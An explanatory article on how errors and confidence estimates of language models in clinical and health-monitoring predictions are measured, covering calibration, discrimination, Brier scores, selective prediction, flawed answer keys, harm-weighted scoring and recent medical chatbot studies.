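# Measuring and checking the errors of language models in clinical and health-monitoring predictions

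## What language models predict about health, and what counts as an error

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers adjust billions of numbers in the program until it is good at predicting how existing text continues, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Patients describe their symptoms to them, doctors paste in a case and ask for a second opinion, researchers feed in hospital records to estimate who is likely to die, and smartwatch owners ask what a month of heart-rate readings means. Many of the answers are good, but the wrong ones tend to sound just as fluent and assured, so a reader cannot identify them by tone.

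### From a case description to an answer

Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, three weeks after a knee operation. She weighs 80 kg, her heart rate is 112 beats a minute, her blood oxygen saturation is 91% (healthy people are usually above 95%), and her kidneys clear 25 millilitres of blood a minute, roughly a quarter of normal. A doctor types this into a language model and asks for the most likely diagnosis.

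A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic combine these lists into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred repetitions. Any medical information the model uses comes from the numbers adjusted during training or from documents added to the question, not from a built-in table of diseases and symptoms.

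One setting, the temperature T, governs how the scores become probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose each diagnosis is a single token, and that at temperature T = 1 the probabilities are 0.6 for pulmonary embolism (a clot lodged in an artery of the lung), 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.1 for heart failure. The program draws at random from these. Two runs on the same text agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so a doctor who asks twice will get two different diagnoses slightly more than half the time. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two runs then agree about 65% of the time. At T = 0 the program always takes the most probable token. (Answers can still differ, because commercial systems process many requests together and rounding errors can vary between runs.) The 0.6 is the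 probability of a next token, and we have no reason yet to treat it as the probability that this woman has a clot.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a chance choice early in the reasoning can determine the answer. For example, if the text happens to open with the knee operation, which raises the risk of clots, the rest is more likely to favour embolism. The reasoning is also generated text, and has faults of its own. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) used a second model to grade the reasoning that GPT-4o and other models of that generation produced about patient records, and the most common faults were unsupported claims and omissions.

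Software usually converts sensor readings to text as well ("08:00 71, 08:05 74" and so on), though some research systems first pass the signal through a separate network. The model also generates its reply, such as "72 beats per minute", as a string of tokens. Unless the system runs code or sends the table to a calculator, the number may depend more on what usually follows such a table than on the average of the column.

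A model's answer can also vary with how the user words the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios that doctors had helped to write, and assigned them either a chatbot or a source of their own choice. In an example from The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), two participants described the same bad headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light a little differently, and one of them got a reply that treated the problem as minor. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time when the researchers entered the full scenarios, but below 35% of the time when participants described them. GPT-4o was among the models tested, so the exact figures are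 dated.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model they tested did worse on the changed versions.

### A choice, a probability or a measurement

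A diagnosis is a choice that can be judged right or wrong against a reference answer from a scan or a panel of experts. A treatment plan contains several choices, which Wu and colleagues score against a list of actions that specialists have rated. This separates errors of commission (recommending something harmful) from errors of omission (leaving out something the patient needs).

Suppose the doctor asks instead for the woman's risk of dying in hospital, and the model outputs 12%. Her survival would not refute that figure, nor would it refute a figure of 40%. A predicted probability can only be checked over many patients. If the 12% predictions are accurate, about 120 of every 1,000 people who receive one should die. Statisticians call this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. A predicted risk is the chance that something will happen to the patient,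 which is different from the model's confidence that its answer is correct, as in "pulmonary embolism, 90% sure". For a yes-or-no diagnosis the two can be the same number, which is probably why people confuse them.

Errors in measured quantities such as heart rate have a size and a direction, so counting answers as right or wrong throws away most of the information. If a watch-based estimate is 72 beats per minute and an electrocardiogram gives 75, the error is too small to matter, but an error of 40 beats could hide an emergency. Agreement between repeated estimates can also mislead, since ten estimates may cluster tightly around the wrong value. A fitness score has a true value only if someone has tied it to something measurable, such as oxygen uptake on a treadmill. Without that, one can check whether the score is stable but not whether it is correct.

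### Why an answer is wrong

If the model's diagnosis for the breathless woman is wrong, the fault could lie in several places. The model may lack the medicine, because its training text was thin, outdated or mistaken on the point. It may have the medicine and get the patient wrong. *Med-HEAL* (2026), which examines answers about hospital discharge summaries, includes a patient who had a total hip replacement and a model's answer that named a different operation, the insertion of a metal rod into the bone. Other answers mixed up several summaries or put events in the wrong order. A model may also invent something, say a scan result that nobody recorded or a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Or every fact may be right and the conclusion still not follow, as when an answer rules out a lung clot because the chest X-ray is normal. (Many patients with a clot have a normal X-ray.)

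The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) includes a scheme for detecting medical errors in model output. Its eight categories separate these causes, but they also include leaving out clinically important information. Omission is better understood as a symptom, since missing knowledge, a misread record or bad reasoning can each produce it. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted.

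When the model has the patient's record, faulty reasoning seems to be a larger problem than factual error. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) sorted 178 failures in reviews of 148 British patients' medicines. Only 25 were factual: invented content, gaps in pharmacology or misapplied guidelines. The other 153 concerned context. In 51 of these the system was overconfident and acted too early, in 49 it failed to adjust a standard protocol to the individual, in 30 it misunderstood how health care works in practice, and in 23 it proposed steps in an unsafe order.

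*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion for diagnosis. Reviewers found reasoning errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations across 17 models, with rates ranging from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. Typically, the model had stopped looking once it had found something, or had settled on a diagnosis too soon. The models rarely invented information. Another group of researchers, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), concluded that "LLMs collapse prematurely into single answers."

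Whether a mistake repeats also matters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The same model with the same instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Asking again can expose them, but it doesn't expose a misconception the model learned from its training text or a systematic flaw in its reasoning, because the model repeats the wrong answer.

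### Uncertainty in the model and in the case

In some cases, nobody could determine the right answer from the information given. Suppose doctors followed 100 patients who all matched the woman's description, and 70 turned out to have a clot. "Pulmonary embolism" would then be the best available answer, but even a perfect model, which would give it with 70% confidence, would be wrong for the other 30 patients. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, and they call the rest, which comes from ignorance, epistemic. For example, a model trained on few patients like her might give 50% or 95%, and better training would bring it closer to 70%.

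Which kind of uncertainty a prediction has depends on the information available. A CT scan of the lung arteries would show whether there is a clot in most of these patients, so the uncertainty comes more from the limited description than from the woman's condition. But no test today can settle whether she will die in hospital. If the model lacks knowledge, the doctor has reason to ask a specialist or a better model, but if the description contains too little information to decide, the doctor has reason to order the scan, because a second opinion on the same few lines of text can't replace it.

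### How often chatbots answer health questions badly

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. They found 15,555 conversations about health, with replies from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated each reply for the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of any safeguards, and gave it an overall safety score from 1 to 7. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted 3 or below as high-risk.

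By that definition, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The median score was 6, so most conversations went well. Requests for general health information were high-risk 8–12% of the time, compared with 33–48% for questions about symptoms or an existing condition, which are closest to a request for a diagnosis. The high-risk share rose with newer models in all four countries, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though this finding is based on rather few conversations.

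The researchers then rescored 5,657 of the conversations, giving the judge a profile of what each user had disclosed in earlier chats. With the profile, about a quarter of the conversations previously rated low-risk were rated high-risk. For example, advice to fast is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the chat history usually already included the detail that made the advice dangerous.

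A model, not a clinician, judged the conversations. One author read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, which supports the flags but doesn't show what the judge missed. The users were paid crowdworkers, and nobody followed up on what happened to them. "One in five" is best read as how often a strict reviewer would object to a conversation, not how often someone came to harm. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used physician-written criteria to assess the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, and found rates in a similar range. Among summaries whose criteria covered inaccurate or harmful content, the share containing it ranged from 13.0% to 35.4%, depending on the theme.

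News reports in April 2026 gave a higher figure, half of all answers. It comes from an audit in the journal BMJ Open that put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) in February 2025. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that expert raters judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. But the researchers had written the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they concede in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that this may have inflated the result. Two other findings are harder to attribute to the way the questions were written. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions, and none produced a fully accurate list of references, so invention is evidently a bigger problem when the model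 has to supply the facts itself.

Wu and colleagues tested how 20 recent models and 4 specialised clinical tools answered doctors' questions. Depending on the system, following the advice unchanged could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing.

### The breathless patient

For the woman in the emergency department, the model's answer is "pulmonary embolism", with a confidence of 90%. It also proposes 80 mg of enoxaparin, a drug that keeps clots from growing, every 12 hours, which is the standard dose for someone who weighs 80 kg. But the kidneys remove enoxaparin from the body, and hers clear only 25 millilitres a minute. For patients whose kidneys clear less than 30, the usual recommendation is 80 mg once a day, because the drug otherwise builds up and can cause bleeding.

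The diagnosis may be right and the dose wrong. The 90% applies only to the diagnosis, so the doctor can't use it to judge the dose. It may also be inaccurate for the diagnosis. If 70 in 100 such patients have a clot, the figure is 20 points too high, even if this patient is one of the 70. The doctor has perhaps a minute to decide what to do with the answer, and needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and what could catch the error.

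## How an uncertainty estimate is scored

The doctor with the breathless patient can't check a confidence of 90% against one case. A researcher can check it against many, by giving the model questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. Suppose a model names a diagnosis for each of 100 patients and attaches a confidence of 90%, 60% or 30% to each answer, with these invented results:

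| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 60% | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. This model is overconfident at the top of the scale, where answers given with 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time, and underconfident lower down. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. This model can do that to some extent, since its share of right answers falls from 80% to 40% as its confidence falls.

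Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. Of the 100 answers, 69 were right, so a model that attached 69% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor couldn't tell which answers to distrust. If the model instead wrote 99%, 98% and 97% in place of 90%, 60% and 30%, the ranking and therefore the discrimination would stay the same, but answers with "97% confidence" would be right 40% of the time. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because anyone with enough checked answers can convert 97% back to 40%, but no conversion can separate answers that all have the same number. The distinction also applies to predicted risk, where discrimination means higher risks for patients who have the event than for those who don't. *Calibration*, an overview of medical risk models, describes calibration as the aspect that researchers often overlook.

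The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Every gap in the table is 10 percentage points, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10.

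For discrimination the usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The table gives 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,092 pairs and ties in 685. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 1,434.5 / 2,139 = 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. For predicted risk, each pair consists of a patient with the event and a patient without it.

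A low ECE is weak evidence on its own. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 97% confidence has an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### The Brier score

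The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (q_i − y_i)²

Each right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the 90% group adds 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5. The 60% group adds 21 × 0.16 + 9 × 0.36 = 6.6, and the 30% group adds 8 × 0.49 + 12 × 0.09 = 5.0. Dividing the total of 20.1 by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.201, where a lower score is better.

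A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or by hedging. Suppose an answer is right with true probability p and the model states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The plain distance |q − y| is not proper. For an answer with p = 0.7, the expected distance is 0.42 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%, so a developer who minimised that distance would end up with a model that always states complete certainty.

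The remainder, p(1 − p), is uncertainty that restating the confidence can't remove. If the model in the table had given 80%, 70% and 40%, matching its accuracy in each group, it would have scored 0.191, so its poor calibration adds 0.010 to its score. A constant 69% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.214, worse than the original model, because it doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. The p(1 − p) term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across groups of patients. If 2% of patients have a disease, predicting a 2% risk for everyone scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but doesn't help identify who has the disease.

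*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures on whether they are proper and whether they serve a single purpose, either describing statistical performance or accounting correctly for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen meet both criteria. Only the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

### How the groups change the calibration error

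Merging groups can lower the ECE without changing any answers, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another. If we merge the 90% and 60% groups of the table, their average confidence is 78.75% and their accuracy is 76.25%, and the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.04. With all 100 answers in one group, confidence and accuracy are both 69% and the ECE is zero.

Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If a model correctly gives each of ten answers an 80% chance of being right, luck alone will put the observed accuracy about 10 points away from 80% on average, so a perfectly calibrated model gets a poor ECE. With 1,000 answers in the group, the average gap shrinks to about 1 point. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this trade-off for models that classify clinical conditions. It also found far worse calibration for conditions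 that were present than for those that were absent, however many groups the researchers used. An overall ECE can hide that difference.

The choice of groups affects ECE more for language models, because they tend to state the same few round numbers as their confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a general-knowledge exam differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 groups and 20. Most of the stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many answers to a different group. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by adding groups only while accuracy still rises with confidence from each group to the next. Another remedy is to use the Brier score instead, as *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) does when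 the two measures favour different methods.

### What withholding the least certain answers buys

A doctor may prefer fewer answers if those that remain are more reliable. To see what the exchange costs, rank the answers by confidence, keep only the top part, and measure the error rate among those kept. The share kept is the answer rate. (Many papers call it coverage and call the plot a risk–coverage curve, where "risk" means the error rate.)

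Of the 100 answers in the table, 31 are wrong. Withholding the 20 answers at 30% confidence removes 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, which is probably worthwhile if a person can take over those cases. Of the 80 answers left, 19 are wrong, or 24%. Withholding the 30 answers at 60% confidence as well removes another 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones. That leaves 50 answers, of which 10 are wrong, or 20%. No threshold can bring the error rate below 20%, because those 50 answers all have the highest confidence the model gives.

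*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) compares a curve of error rate against answer rate with two others. In the first, answers are withheld at random, and the error rate stays at 31% whatever the answer rate. In the second, the answers are ranked perfectly, so all the wrong ones are withheld before any correct ones, and the error rate reaches zero once the answer rate has dropped to 69%.

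Researchers often compress the curve into the area under it, where R_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers:

Area = (1/N) Σ_i R_i

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that shows how much each error adds to the score. A wrong answer raises R_i at its own rank and at every rank below it. With 100 answers, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 500 times as much as one at the bottom.

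The area also grows with the overall error rate, so a weak model that ranks its answers perfectly can score worse than a strong model that ranks them badly. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which refers the least certain cervical smears, notes that pooling its five test sets can give an appreciably different area from averaging them. For a clinic, the error rate at an acceptable answer rate is more useful than the area.

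### When the reference answer is wrong

Every score so far depends on the reference answers being correct. Suppose the answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 10% of the time, and a model is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in each answer. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, the model will match the key in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases, so it will look 9 points overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

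Clinicians often disagree when they supply the reference judgments. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, includes physicians' judgments on whether a chatbot's reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians and found that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Removing the votes of seven outliers changed that figure by only 0.06 points, so a few harsh markers did not cause the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case, and nothing the researchers measured predicted it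 well.

Other answer keys contain plain mistakes. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether models can work out medical scores from patient notes, and its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind the answer key. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had a newer model recompute each score five times without seeing the original answer. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. One answer came from a script that counted part of a coma score twice, and another included a correction for high blood sugar even though the patient's blood sugar was low. Three physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed scores. They agreed with the new answer 37 times and with the original 10 times.

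Leading models from early 2026 scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answer key. The same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected key. A language model produced most of the corrections, so part of that gain could come from mistakes it shares with the models being scored.

Exam questions have the same problem on a smaller scale. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that can't be answered because they refer to a missing image or summary. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, though no clinician checked those judgments. Removing the doubtful questions, along with others on which the best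 models disagreed, did not change the models' ranking. Bad answer keys may therefore distort estimates of accuracy and calibration more than comparisons between models.

The question format matters much more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices from questions that could be answered without them, average accuracy on those questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Questions about real patients don't come with answer choices, so confidence that matches accuracy on a multiple-choice exam may be far too high for an open question.

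### Scoring the steps before the diagnosis

A correct final diagnosis can also hide earlier failures. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and had to list the possible diagnoses (the differential), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan the treatment. The researchers ran every case three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses.

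According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. But failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

The scoring rule partly explains why these figures seem to contradict each other. A response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets the whole list right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, but a model also fails under this rule if it lists one disease too many. The failure rate therefore shows that fully correct lists are hard to produce,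 but it is weaker evidence of why.

The researchers also propose a combined score. They plot accuracy at five stages as the corners of a pentagon and take its area as a share of the largest possible, so that one weak stage pulls the total down. The scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than for plain accuracy. Much of the extra spread arises because area grows with the square of the lengths (0.80² = 0.64 and 0.88² = 0.77). The combined score and plain accuracy ranked the models almost identically.

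The study has other limits. The researchers left optional reasoning modes off, a single student marked each response, and no clinicians took the test for comparison. Several of the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, now have stronger successors. But the case for scoring each stage doesn't depend on those details, because a doctor who consults a model before the scan results are in needs the list of possibilities more than the final label.

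### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy counts a poor choice of cough syrup and a missed lung clot as one error each. A score that reflects safety has to weight errors by how much they could harm the patient. It also has to count advice the model failed to give, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by recommending nothing.

NOHARM is a test that Wu and colleagues built from primary care doctors' questions to specialists. For its 100 cases, the researchers listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for carrying it out. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the action's value is uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

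Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, and calculate

Recall = weight of the appropriate actions the model recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

Precision = weight of the appropriate actions the model recommended / weight of all rated actions it recommended

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the appropriate actions for the breathless woman are an urgent scan of the lung arteries (weight 24), a follow-up appointment (1) and advice about compression stockings (1). A model that recommends only the last two covers two of the three actions (67%), but its weighted recall is 2/26, or 8%.

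Recall was worse than precision for nearly every model, as one would expect when most severe errors are omissions. Because omissions can cause severe harm, the models also need to be compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst system, so even that system's advice was safer than none by this measure.

The weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values, not because they judged one severe harm to equal 24 mild ones. The physicians' ratings were fairly consistent, with all three scores within two points of each other for 95.5% of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. A language model matched each reply to the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where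 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but it often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it, which would inflate the omissions. By contrast, requiring severe ratings to be unanimous reduces the number of harms counted as severe.

A second test, *IatroBench* (2026), found the same imbalance using an analysis plan registered in advance. Average omission harm for six models ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while harm from bad recommendations was below 0.5 for four of them and at most 0.61. Claude Opus did the scoring and was also one of the six models, with the lowest omission harm, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

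### How many checked cases support a claim of safety

Suppose reviewers check n answers and find no dangerous error. The true error rate p may still be above zero, because a run of n safe answers has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, and the approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 cases without an error, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. With 30 such cases, a common size for a small pilot, reviewers can't rule out an error rate of nearly one in ten. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous error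 per 1,000 answers, they need about 3,000 cases without any, or about 4,700 if they find one.

Even a large review gives only an imprecise estimate of how often a rare error occurs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* assessed roughly 1,470 outputs from a system for African primary care. Two outputs were irrelevant to the case, a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval extends to 0.5%. Major gaps in reasoning or misleading information appeared in 24 outputs, or 1.6%, with an interval from 1.0% to 2.4%.

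The 3/n rule assumes independent cases, so it gives too low an upper limit when a test includes several correlated versions of each case. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results for the same case. The standard correction divides 1,100 by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which gives the equivalent of about 116 to 183 independent cases. If a system made no severe error in all 1,100 tasks, the upper limit on its severe-error rate would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, not the 0.3% calculated by treating every task as independent.

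The rule also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed an error. A reviewer who checks only the diagnosis would approve the answer about the breathless woman and miss that the enoxaparin dose was twice the maximum for her kidney function. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous errors, the limit doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "no serious harm" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long.

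## Confidence taken from a single answer

The doctor's model answered "pulmonary embolism" with 90% confidence. A figure like that can come from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, a number it writes when asked for its confidence, or signs of doubt in its written reasoning. All three methods need only one answer, so they take much less computation than asking the same question ten or twenty times.

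### The probability of the answer's tokens

If an answer consists of the tokens w_1 to w_n, the model gives it the probability

P(answer) = p(w_1) × p(w_2 | w_1) × … × p(w_n | w_1 … w_{n−1})

If a model gives "pulmonary" a probability of 0.5 and then "embolism" a probability of 0.96, the answer "pulmonary embolism" has a probability of 0.48, the product of the two. Every extra token shrinks the product, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Many researchers average the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.73 here, but easily guessed tokens, such as "embolism" after "pulmonary", raise the average.

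This method requires access to the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers has them, but users of a commercial model depend on what the provider releases. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) requested the five most probable tokens at the point where GPT-6 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, gave its answer. They received only one token for 758 of 915 diagnostic cases.

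A more basic problem is that the same diagnosis can have several names. Suppose the model gives "pulmonary embolism" a probability of 0.48, "PE" 0.22, "blood clot in the lung" 0.12 and "pneumonia" 0.16. The first three mean the same thing, so the model gives a clot a total probability of 0.82, but the answer it writes has a probability of only 0.48. Tang and Chen (2026) note in *OmniMed-Jev* that the probability of a string is not directly the probability of the decision behind it. One remedy is to fix a list of options, compute the probability of each as a piece of text, and divide each by the total. With "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia" as the only options, the clot gets 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16) = 0.75.

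Confidence taken from a single answer can be badly calibrated. Tang and Chen trained the same small medical model in two ways, once to write its answers about medical images as text and once to output a probability for each listed option directly. The two versions were about equally accurate, except that the text version was better at counting cells. But the text version's expected calibration error was 0.26 for classifying images and 0.30 for findings on chest X-rays, compared with 0.08 and 0.01 for the direct version. The direct version was also trained on more labels per image, so the output format may not explain the whole difference.

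Written reasoning makes token probabilities less useful. If the reasoning ends with "so this is most likely a pulmonary embolism", the model will then give that diagnosis a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this in a small model that answered general-knowledge questions, where the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36. Their AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method in that test, so small differences near the top of the scale still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics problems the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to guessing.

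Switching the reasoning off does not solve the problem. On the 915 diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol without reasoning was right 79% of the time, but its token probabilities averaged 96%. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho had the model write down its probabilities instead, they averaged 89% and were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.67).

### The number the model states

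Users can get a model's stated confidence without special access, by asking for it. Researchers usually ask for the answer first and then the confidence, sometimes in a separate message that repeats the question and answer. The stated number need not match the model's internal probabilities, and it may depend as much on the wording of the request as on any real uncertainty.

Confidence scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, as they did for GPT-5.2 in the previous section. In late September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol, against Jev, which TypeSafe AI had released that month. The user gives Jev a case, a question and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer in a single pass, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies. GPT-6 Sol received the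 same questions and options, and had to write its choice and a probability for every option.

The table gives results on two of the four tests, with GPT-6 Sol at its default level of reasoning. MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and DiagnosisArena-MCQ has 915 difficult cases from published case reports.

| Test | System | Accuracy | Answers given at least 0.9 | Share of those that were wrong | AUROC |
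|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 93.2% | 14.1% | 0.801 |
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 74.8% | 52.9% | 6.6% | 0.845 |
| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 71.1% | 8.9% | 0.768 |
| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | Jev | 59.8% | 17.3% | 24.1% | 0.645 |

On MetaMedQA, Jev made 346 errors and GPT-6 Sol made 237. But Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 48 of its errors, while GPT-6 Sol did so for 180. A doctor who accepted every answer at 0.9 or above would have accepted nearly four times as many wrong answers from GPT-6 Sol, even though it was the more accurate system.

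That comparison overstates Jev's advantage, because the same doctor would have received far fewer answers from it. If GPT-6 Sol's confidence threshold is raised until it answers 52.8% of the questions, 94.2% of those answers are right. Jev gets 93.9% right when it answers 49.7%. GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores are therefore about as useful as Jev's for choosing which answers to accept, provided that someone has first worked out where to set the threshold. Jev's advantage is that its stated confidence of 0.9 is closer to its actual accuracy, at least on exam questions. That advantage disappears on the difficult cases, since about a quarter of Jev's most confident answers were wrong.

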